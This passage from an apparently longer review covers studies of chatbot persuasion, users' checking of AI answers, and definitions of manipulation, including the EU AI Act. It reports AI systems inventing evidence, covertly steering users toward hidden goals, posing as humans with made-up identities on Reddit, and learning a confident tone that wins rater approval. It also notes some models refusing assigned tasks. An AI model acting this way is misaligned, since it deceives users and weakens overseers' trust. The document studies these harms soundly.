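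Arguing for the theory had much less effect than arguing against it. The share of people willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both borderline results, and didn't clearly change with Gemini. With GPT-5.2 it fell by 20.8 points. Costello and colleagues report that, across all conversations, debunking shifted willingness to post 28 times as much as promotion did, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate that figure. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted it about three times as much.

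Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. In support of this, the gap between debunking and promotion was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. But at least 23.9% of people must have been willing to post in support beforehand, since the share fell by that many points, even though all of them had described themselves as unsure.

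Nobody posted anything, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. People may be less careful on a real site, where friends reward them with likes. A false belief can also do harm without being shared, for example by leading someone to refuse a vaccine.

### When few facts exist yet

A chatbot arguing against a decades-old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of rebuttals, but hardly any exist in the days after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people who suspected a conspiracy within days of two such events: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants).

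Talking to a Gemini model lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points compared with reading a fact-checked list of 15 facts about the event behind the theory. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message was enough to lower belief, so the advantage over the list may come more from answering each person's own reasons than from the back-and-forth.

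Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the chatbot relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how much was uncertain, asked people what evidence would change their minds and encouraged them to use credible sources. A chatbot allowed to invent evidence wouldn't have had to stress the uncertainty, but nobody has tested one on events this recent.

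The evidence for lasting benefits is mixed. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking the truth would be hidden from most people. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no clear effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

The debunking chatbot also made a serious error in 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death. It told people that he had not been murdered, perhaps because its training text ended before the shooting. Only seven of those conversations were with people the study counted as conspiracy believers, and excluding them barely changed the immediate results.

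## What gets people to check

Feedback made people warier of a bad assistant, but it required someone to supply the right answers. Telling a chatbot to be accurate made it less misleading, but only its operator can do that. Other researchers have tried to help users protect themselves with a search button, sources, a verification tool, a warning or practice at judging claims.

A good remedy reduces people's reliance on a chatbot's wrong answers without reducing their reliance on its right ones. A remedy that made people reject everything the chatbot wrote would protect them from its errors, but they would also lose all its right answers.

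### A search button beside the chatbot

Many users regard hallucinations as a minor problem because they can always look the answer up. Yazan and colleagues tested how well this works with 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions for 10 pence per right answer. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six, and a button that opened a Google search. People could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

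People's odds of answering correctly were still nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They did notice some errors, since their odds of choosing the chatbot's answer were about three times as high when it was right.

However, participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for every question, and 63 never opened any. Only 54 opened one for some questions but not others, although 115 wrote afterwards that they checked selectively. The researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to look alike, so people had little to help them decide which to check.

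Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary web page and more likely to check the chatbot's answer by sending it another message. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and caught this one making mistakes.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites weren't more accurate. This is partly because the researchers picked the most common misleading answers in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. For the country with the most forest per person, for example, the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. A quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more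 likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing this as an alternative way to check. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other tools more than they usually did. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than from the extra check.

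Everyone in this experiment could search, so the experiment can't show how much searching reduced reliance on wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on medical questions in which web search reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy. People with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

### Warm and chatty answers

Half of the participants saw the chatbot's answers in a warm style. The facts were the same, but each answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Warmth made no clear difference to how often people checked, but it doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer.

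Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 1.9 times the odds, and narrowly missed significance. Warmth probably makes people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps them when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided what to trust.

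In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people trust a chattier chatbot more, even when it is "ridiculously wrong". They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

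In both experiments, the researchers changed the style and kept the errors the same. The University of Oxford reported that training a model to sound warm also makes it make more errors, so real products may differ in both style and errors. A warm chatbot could then give people more wrong answers and make them more willing to accept each one.

### A button that checks the answer

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a verification tool could undo the effect of a chatty style. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that let them see whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to press it. A final group had neither the icon nor the button.

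The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and according to McVerry, they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of people pressed the button when it was optional. That is far more often than Pew's searchers opened the sources in Google's summaries, although people who have just agreed to test a product may be unusually willing to try its features.

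Some of the people who chose to press the button may have already doubted the claim, so the button may not have caused all of their scepticism. The assistant also gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether people who checked a true answer would have kept trusting it, or whether the offer of a check alone would have made them suspicious.

### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers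 had prepared the answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity.

The table shows how often people chose the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

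When Theta gave only an answer, people followed it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a trial run had got wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible than the true ones.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 28% did if it included an explanation.

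Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But chatbots normally explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. In that comparison, sources raised agreement with right answers by only about 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 6.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links were real and relevant, and the pages seemed mostly accurate, but a reader still had to find the right passage and notice that it contradicted Theta.

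Some people treated the links themselves as evidence. "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible," one wrote, and 29 people said they had rejected answers that came without sources. This rule of thumb works only if the sources are good, so it would have misled people using the health chatbots that gave faulty references.

### When an answer contradicts itself

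Three of the twelve wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

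The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradiction in its explanation, but one might have put people off those answers too.

Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight inconsistencies for the user. That seems sensible, but they tested only inconsistencies people had to spot for themselves.

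Asking the chatbot to reconsider was less useful. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then had them try again using prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Most of the original answers were right, which limits how many could improve, but ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases and only three people switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

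### Warnings before an argument

Icons may have little effect because people have seen hundreds of them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph instead. The paragraph explained that language models can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

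In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some people saw a warning before the conversation and others didn't.

The warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no clear difference, so a general warning seems to work about as well as a specific one.

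The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two calculations give different results because they weight the topics differently, and the size of the shift varied greatly between topics.

On the other hand, some of the 8.4 points probably didn't come from persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against the person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either calculation suggests.

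On a 100-point scale, people's trust in generative AI fell only 0.8 points more with a warning than without one, a difference that chance could explain. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But a measure of general trust doesn't show whether warned people also became less willing to accept accurate information. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this and leave it to future work.

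The experiments can't settle it indirectly either, because the political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who resisted the chatbot wasn't necessarily closer to the truth. The results also don't show whether warned people examined the arguments more carefully or just gave all of them less weight.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's debunking chatbot still persuaded people who had read a warning about its purpose, though the warning didn't mention manipulation or selective evidence.

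### Chatbots that tell and chatbots that ask

These remedies all work while people are using the chatbot. Another approach is to make people better at judging claims on their own. To do this, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recommend chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Valdemar Danry says that people are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot that simply tells them the answer, and that one that asks them questions is better at teaching them to find the truth themselves.

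In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people complete three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the Web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. The chatbot mostly told people the answer. Afterwards, participants judged new items without help.

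The conversations raised accuracy on the items people had discussed by 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so its advice was reliable, and the study can't show how often people would have followed wrong advice.

Accuracy on the new items tested at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Both tests came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News describes the fall as one from before the study started. Accuracy on the test at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

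A permanent loss of skill should also have shown up clearly at the start of the final session, but it didn't. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the difference. They had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom might also have made people worse. But the decline came almost entirely from people increasingly taking fake items for real, which boredom doesn't obviously explain.

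The case for asking guiding questions comes from a separate analysis of the conversations. A language model labelled 21 tactics the chatbot had used, and the researchers looked for links between these tactics and how well people later spotted fake items. Guiding questions had a modest positive correlation of 0.29 with later accuracy, but with this many tactics, a few correlations of that size can easily arise by chance.

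Guiding questions also had a stronger correlation, 0.46, with accuracy *before* the conversations. The researchers read this as a sign of learning between sessions, but the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. People tended to do worse after the chatbot asked how confident they were, with a correlation of −0.42.

### Testing the difference

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system of the same name that they had built. Its guided version was closer to asking than telling. People chose which evidence to explore, such as a source's record or the arguments on each side, and the system invited them to make a provisional judgment as they went. Another version, closer to telling, gave people a suggested verdict with sources. A control group read unrelated news.

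The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to these three groups. Later, they recruited another 321 people to check claims with whatever websites and tools they normally used. Ten days after the first session, those who returned judged claims without help. The table shows the percentage of claims each group judged correctly.

| Group | Right after the session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
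|---|---|---|---|
| Guided version | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Suggested verdict | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |
| Own search | 73.2 | not tested | 77.1 |

The guided version and the suggested verdict helped equally at first. Ten days later, neither group judged new claims better than people who had only read unrelated news. So guiding people through the evidence once didn't teach them to check. This only partly tests Danry's advice, because Althea still found and summarised the evidence for them. A chatbot that withheld its help for longer might teach more.

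The AI groups didn't do measurably worse than the control group on new claims either, so a single session caused no clear loss of skill. Repeated use over months could still cause one, as the MIT researchers fear. In both their study and this one, having a chatbot show people how to detect false claims wasn't enough to make them better at it.

The people who searched for themselves did best on new claims, by about 16 points. Churina and colleagues see this as a sign that unaided practice builds lasting skill. But only 46% of this group returned, compared with 67–75% of the other groups, and those who did may have been more capable or motivated. The researchers report that the advantage remains after a worst-case adjustment for dropouts, but they didn't assign this group at random. One session without feedback also seems unlikely to have taught people so much.

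Practice also has a drawback. People rated the self-search group's follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, the lowest rating in the study. In earlier interviews with eight people, many gave up on checking a claim by themselves within five minutes.

### Cheaper checks and better-placed doubt

The remedies with the best results made checking easier (a lower c in the checking calculation) or made people less sure that the answer was right (a lower p). A link beside the answer saves a search, and a verification button saves reading the page. A warning lowers p before the conversation starts, while a contradiction lowers it for one particular answer. Explanations and a warm tone probably discourage checking by raising p whether or not the answer is right.

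Kim and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much opening a source helps. People who opened one spent about a minute longer on the question than people who didn't. When Theta was wrong, people who didn't open a source got about 76 of every 100 answers wrong, and people who did got about 13 fewer wrong. If the two groups were otherwise alike, checking caught about 17% of the errors that people would have accepted, so d = 0.17.

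For someone who is 90% sure of an answer, a one-minute check that catches 17% of errors is worth doing only if acting on an error would waste at least about an hour (1 / (0.1 × 0.17) ≈ 59 minutes). If a warning lowered that person's confidence to 70%, the check would be worth doing for an error that would waste about 20 minutes. If a button took six seconds and caught half of all errors, someone who was still 90% sure should press it if an error would waste more than two minutes. The figures for the button are invented, but they show why nearly half of people might press one when few open a link.

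The search button in Yazan and colleagues' experiment offered much less help. It hardly made checking easier, because people already knew how to search. Searching was also unlikely to reveal the chatbot's mistake, because the results often contained the same one.

Doubt helps most when people direct it at wrong answers. In the same experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, but the drop was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones, and they ended up slightly less accurate overall. A source that contradicts the answer is more useful than general suspicion because it gives people a reason to reject that particular answer.

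This kind of help depends on the chatbot's provider to add good links and a button that reports errors. A dishonest provider can link only to pages that support its side, or make the button confirm whatever the chatbot has written. A general warning is less precise, but a teacher or a newspaper can give it without the provider's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before the conversation, and one heard in school months earlier might have much less effect.

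## Whether a misleading answer is manipulation

A provider that rigged its verification button to confirm falsehoods would be manipulating its users by almost anyone's definition. Most misleading answers are harder to classify, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Three examples bring out the disagreement:

- The Moon summary is the AI Overview that wrongly put Artemis II in orbit around the Moon, an error nobody wanted.
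- The conspiracy chatbot is the one that Costello and colleagues told to argue for theories that were nearly all false.
- The confident chatbot learned to sound certain because people approved of answers that sounded certain, although nobody told it to.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that when developers train a model on people's ratings, authoritative wording may fool raters into approving wrong answers, so that training rewards the wording. They did not test this explanation. Users gave Claude more thumbs up than average in conversations likely to distort their beliefs, which makes the idea plausible.

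### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, are both open. Deception is a special case of manipulation. For example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house might lie that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a sensible decision based on a false belief.

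The conspiracy chatbot fits this definition well. Listeners could see that it was arguing for a theory, but not that it had invented some of its evidence, and few people can check such claims during a conversation. The Moon summary doesn't fit, because nobody intended the error. The confident chatbot doesn't either, unless its developer notices the effect and keeps it because users like it.

AI researchers still often define manipulation this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested such steering with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had hidden instructions to serve someone else's interests, for example by promoting risky investments.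 In others, its hidden goal was meant to benefit the user.

Shen and colleagues then applied four published methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Software that scans a chatbot's wording for manipulative tactics may therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

### Undisclosed chatbots on Reddit

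A field experiment on Reddit is a clear case of hidden influence. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply without telling anyone that a machine was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

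For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies. Another model compared them, and the system posted the winning reply after a random delay. To personalise some replies, the system guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, in 43% of the comments, and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. In one comment, it wrote "I work in tech" and described construction workers it claimed to have met.

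The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the public in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that an ethical backlash halted the experiment, but by their own chronology it ended before the backlash.

The forum's users had invited other people to change their minds, but they had not agreed to be influenced by a machine that had profiled them and made up a life story. An invented experience is also especially hard to check, because a reader can look up a statistic about trauma but not whether an anonymous stranger lived through the trauma they describe.

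### Manipulation in plain sight

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Mike's tactic is obvious, yet it still seems manipulative.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, whether a salesman's flattery counts as manipulation depends on whether the buyer sees through it. Governments might then conclude that they need only educate the public, rather than restrain manipulators.

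Susser and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the salesman example. They distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, and the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer but failed, just as a thief can try to steal and fail. The guilt trip is harder for them to explain. They suspect that such cases are failed attempts to hide an influence, but Mike hides nothing and still gets his way.

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that a chatbot may be trying to manipulate its users. Someone who has read such a warning can no longer be entirely unaware of the chatbot's influence. But the warning doesn't show which claims are false or what the chatbot has left out, so much of the influence stays hidden.

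### Tricking someone into a mistake

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is focused on something that matters little to the choice.

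The part about attention covers paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes, which take up more of their attention than the risk deserves.

Noggle's definition requires an attempt, so it also includes the conspiracy chatbot and excludes the Moon summary. But philosophers who share his general approach disagree about whether a belief should be judged faulty by the influencer's own standard or by the facts. Suppose a campaigner believes that aircraft are spraying people and sets up a chatbot to tell others. By the campaigner's own standard, this isn't manipulation, because they are trying to share what they think is true. It is manipulation if the facts are the standard, but then an honest teacher whose textbook is wrong is also manipulating students.

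*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the person doing the influencing, which makes it awkward to apply to chatbots. The researchers in the election experiments didn't want their chatbots to make false claims, and it is unclear whether a language model can regard a claim as false the way a liar does, so voters may have heard falsehoods that nobody was trying to make them believe.

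Noggle has since broadened his account to include pressure. In a 2025 version, he argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or a choice against the person's better judgment. Janice's cancelled trip could be the second kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way.

### Not caring whether the reasons are good

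Klenk himself argues that to manipulate someone is to use a method to get them to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. A politician who argues rationally only because rational arguments win votes is manipulating her audience, even if the arguments are good. Manipulation in this sense can be acceptable, as it often is when parents deal with small children.

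Hackenburg and colleagues chose replies by their predicted effect on a person's opinion, which is close to a pure case of manipulation. A reply might have been accurate, but they didn't choose it for its accuracy.

That definition still refers to a manipulator's aims. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces aims with functions, so a system can manipulate people even if nobody meant it to. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, whose function is to keep people watching. It may suggest an extremist video because the video holds attention, not because the viewer has a good reason to watch it.

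On this version, the confident chatbot is manipulative, because training favoured its tone for winning approval rather than for helping users judge the answer. The Moon summary probably isn't manipulative. Google's system fetches pages and links to them, which gives readers some access to the reasons for a claim, and the error was a failure of that process.

If a language model counted as indifferent just because its basic loop never checks whether what it writes is true, everything it wrote would be manipulative, including correct directions to the station. Klenk acknowledges that his view could apply the label "manipulative" to generative AI too broadly.

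### Whether manipulation needs intent

The accounts agree about the conspiracy chatbot and roughly agree about the Moon summary. They disagree about the confident chatbot because Susser et al. and Noggle require intent, while Klenk's later version doesn't.

If manipulation requires intent, misleading someone doesn't always count as manipulating them. Calling someone a manipulator is normally a criticism, and an engineer who made an honest mistake doesn't deserve it. Without a limit like this, a badly worded road sign could count as manipulation.

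But the confident chatbot's tone survived training because people responded well to it, so it isn't an accident like a misprint. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen uses a similar idea to explain how an object can acquire a function that its designer never intended. An office may invent a score for its accounts, but if other offices copy it because people find it appealing, then appealing to people becomes one of its functions.

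Requiring intent also gives a company a reason not to investigate. If it never measures whether a confident tone misleads users, it can truthfully deny that it meant to mislead anyone. Holding developers responsible for effects they could have foreseen can address this problem without changing the definition. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers are responsible for safety whether or not the system has anything like intent.

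### Four ways to examine an AI system

Carroll and colleagues set out four "axes" on which definitions of AI manipulation can differ, rather than proposing a definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour earns it more reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and it doesn't need to be conscious for this. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest to define, because people disagree about which changes are bad.

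The table applies the axes to the three examples. Carroll and colleagues discuss only the confident chatbot, because they focus on manipulation that designers didn't intend.

| | Moon summary | Conspiracy chatbot | Confident chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | No obvious reward for this error | The goal came from instructions, not necessarily from training | Yes, if raters favour certainty |
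| Intent | No sign of any | Plausible, since it fits its arguments to a goal | Unclear |
| Covertness | The error is hard to notice, but nothing is steering the reader | High where it invents evidence | High, since users don't know why it sounds sure |
| Harm | Slight | Depends on what the listener goes on to do | Depends on the question |

An incentive doesn't prove intent, because a system may never learn the behaviour that would earn it the most reward, or may produce it once by chance. One approach Carroll and colleagues describe is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose the confident chatbot had users who distrusted confident answers. If it kept sounding certain, its tone would look like a habit, but if it switched to modest wording that won their approval just as well, its behaviour would be better described as planning.

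Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. People who talked with the conspiracy chatbot believed the theory more right after the conversation than before it. After a second chatbot corrected them, they believed it less than they had at the start. The first conversation alone therefore harmed them, but the experiment as a whole may have done them some good.

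Covertness raises a similar question about what users must know for an influence not to count as covert. Most people who use a chatbot know that a machine is answering, but few know how its developer trained it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one standard will suit every setting.

### The feeling of having understood

Nguyen's argument can explain how an answer ends someone's search whether or not anyone intended it to. It has two premises and a conclusion.

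The first premise is that we take a feeling of clarity as a sign that we can stop inquiring. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so we need a quick way to decide when we have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that we keep inquiring while we feel confused and move on once things seem clear. He calls this a supposition and asks for more research on it.

Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since explanations made people much less likely to write a follow-up question. The explanations may have made the matter feel settled, or they may have answered what people were going to ask.

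One objection to Nguyen's argument is that people often stop searching without feeling that they understand anything. In the film experiments, people adopted a suggested answer even though it explained nothing about why a turtle was green. They may have stopped because they had something to write down. Nguyen claims that clarity is one important signal among several, so this doesn't refute him, but it means his argument explains only some of the cases in which a chatbot's answer ends the search.

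The second premise is that something can produce the feeling of understanding without actual understanding. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement if it is in a legible typeface or if they have seen it before. A richer imitation would also make scattered facts suddenly seem to fit together and new explanations come easily, as they do when someone understands. Conspiracy theories can do this because they explain so much with one hidden plot. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can create this feeling more easily because they can leave out facts that don't fit.

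One objection to this premise is that the feeling is usually a good guide. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue in *The Eureka Heuristic* that moments of insight help people choose the right solution to a problem. Nguyen himself cites research suggesting that ease of thinking is a useful sign of truth where true statements outnumber false ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how a chatbot could weaken the link between a claim feeling clear and being true. Suppose 90% of the claims someone meets are true, and that 80% of true claims feel clear but only 20% of false ones do. A claim that feels clear is then true about 97% of the time (0.72 / 0.74), and one that doesn't is true about 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26). Now suppose a chatbot words false claims so well that 80% of them feel clear too. A claim is then 90% likely to be true whether or not it feels clear. Most of what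 the person believes is still true, but the feeling no longer helps them find the false claims.

Nguyen concludes that anyone who can produce the feeling can use it to get other people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws. This would work best on subjects where mistakes are hard to see. Bridges fall when the theory behind them is bad, but no such test exposes a bad theory of morality, and most people can't test claims about the climate for themselves.

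However, people who have stopped inquiring can start again, as they did when a second chatbot rebutted the conspiracy theories. Producing a feeling of clarity therefore doesn't give anyone lasting control over what people believe if a rival can reply just as clearly. Nguyen responds that a well-designed belief system can prepare its followers for the reply. If they already think that scientists and journalists are part of the plot, they will see a rebuttal as further evidence of it. But a single chatbot answer about a filing deadline has no such defence, and misleads people only because nobody corrects it.

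Nguyen recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept. This has the same drawback as any general warning, since good explanations are also easy to follow. Such suspicion may not always be possible either. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that an experience of clarity may sometimes cause a belief directly, in which case the person may have no chance to treat the experience as only a signal.

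Nguyen also allows that a place can be hostile to our thinking without anyone intending it. He compares such places to minefields, which somebody laid, but also to crumbling ruins and the deep sea. In his terms, the confident chatbot could be hazardous to its users even if it isn't manipulating them. A developer would have good reason to fix it in either case.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these questions into law. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted, the article has four main elements, and a practice is illegal only if it meets them all:

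- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Moon summary doesn't meet the first condition for manipulation, because a factual slip isn't a manipulative technique. The slip also doesn't distort a decision or do significant harm. A wrong drug dose in a summary could change what someone decides and do serious harm, but it would still be hard to call the error a purposeful technique.

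The conspiracy chatbot meets the first element when it invents evidence. The other elements depend on what happens next, because the article concerns behaviour and decisions rather than beliefs. Someone who becomes more certain that aircraft are spraying chemicals hasn't obviously decided anything. If a similar chatbot convinced a parent that a vaccine was part of a plot, and the parent refused it for their child, all four elements could be present.

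Whether the prohibition covers the confident chatbot depends mostly on the word "purposefully". The Act's reference to an objective or effect suggests that a developer need not have wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, and its recitals, which explain its aims, add that nobody need have intended significant harm. But the technique must still be manipulative or deceptive, and it isn't clear whether "purposefully" applies to both words or only to "manipulative". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, proposes identifying purposeful techniques by their incentives, intent and covertness. It treats intent as a systematic pattern rather than human-like reasoning, so a tone that training had reliably produced might qualify. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

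To count as manipulation, the confident chatbot's answer would also have to lead the user to a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", which is difficult to show for any one user. A mistake the user would have made alone doesn't count. By a rough estimate, when people followed a wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's first study, they would have answered correctly on their own only about a third of the time.

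The Reddit experiment shows how far the legal test differs from the philosophical ones. The experiment was intentional and covert, and it used invented identities to make its arguments more credible. Its main recorded effect was that some users said a comment had changed their view. The ban would not cover this experiment, one of the clearest examples of hidden influence by AI, unless a changed view led someone to a decision that was likely to cause significant harm.
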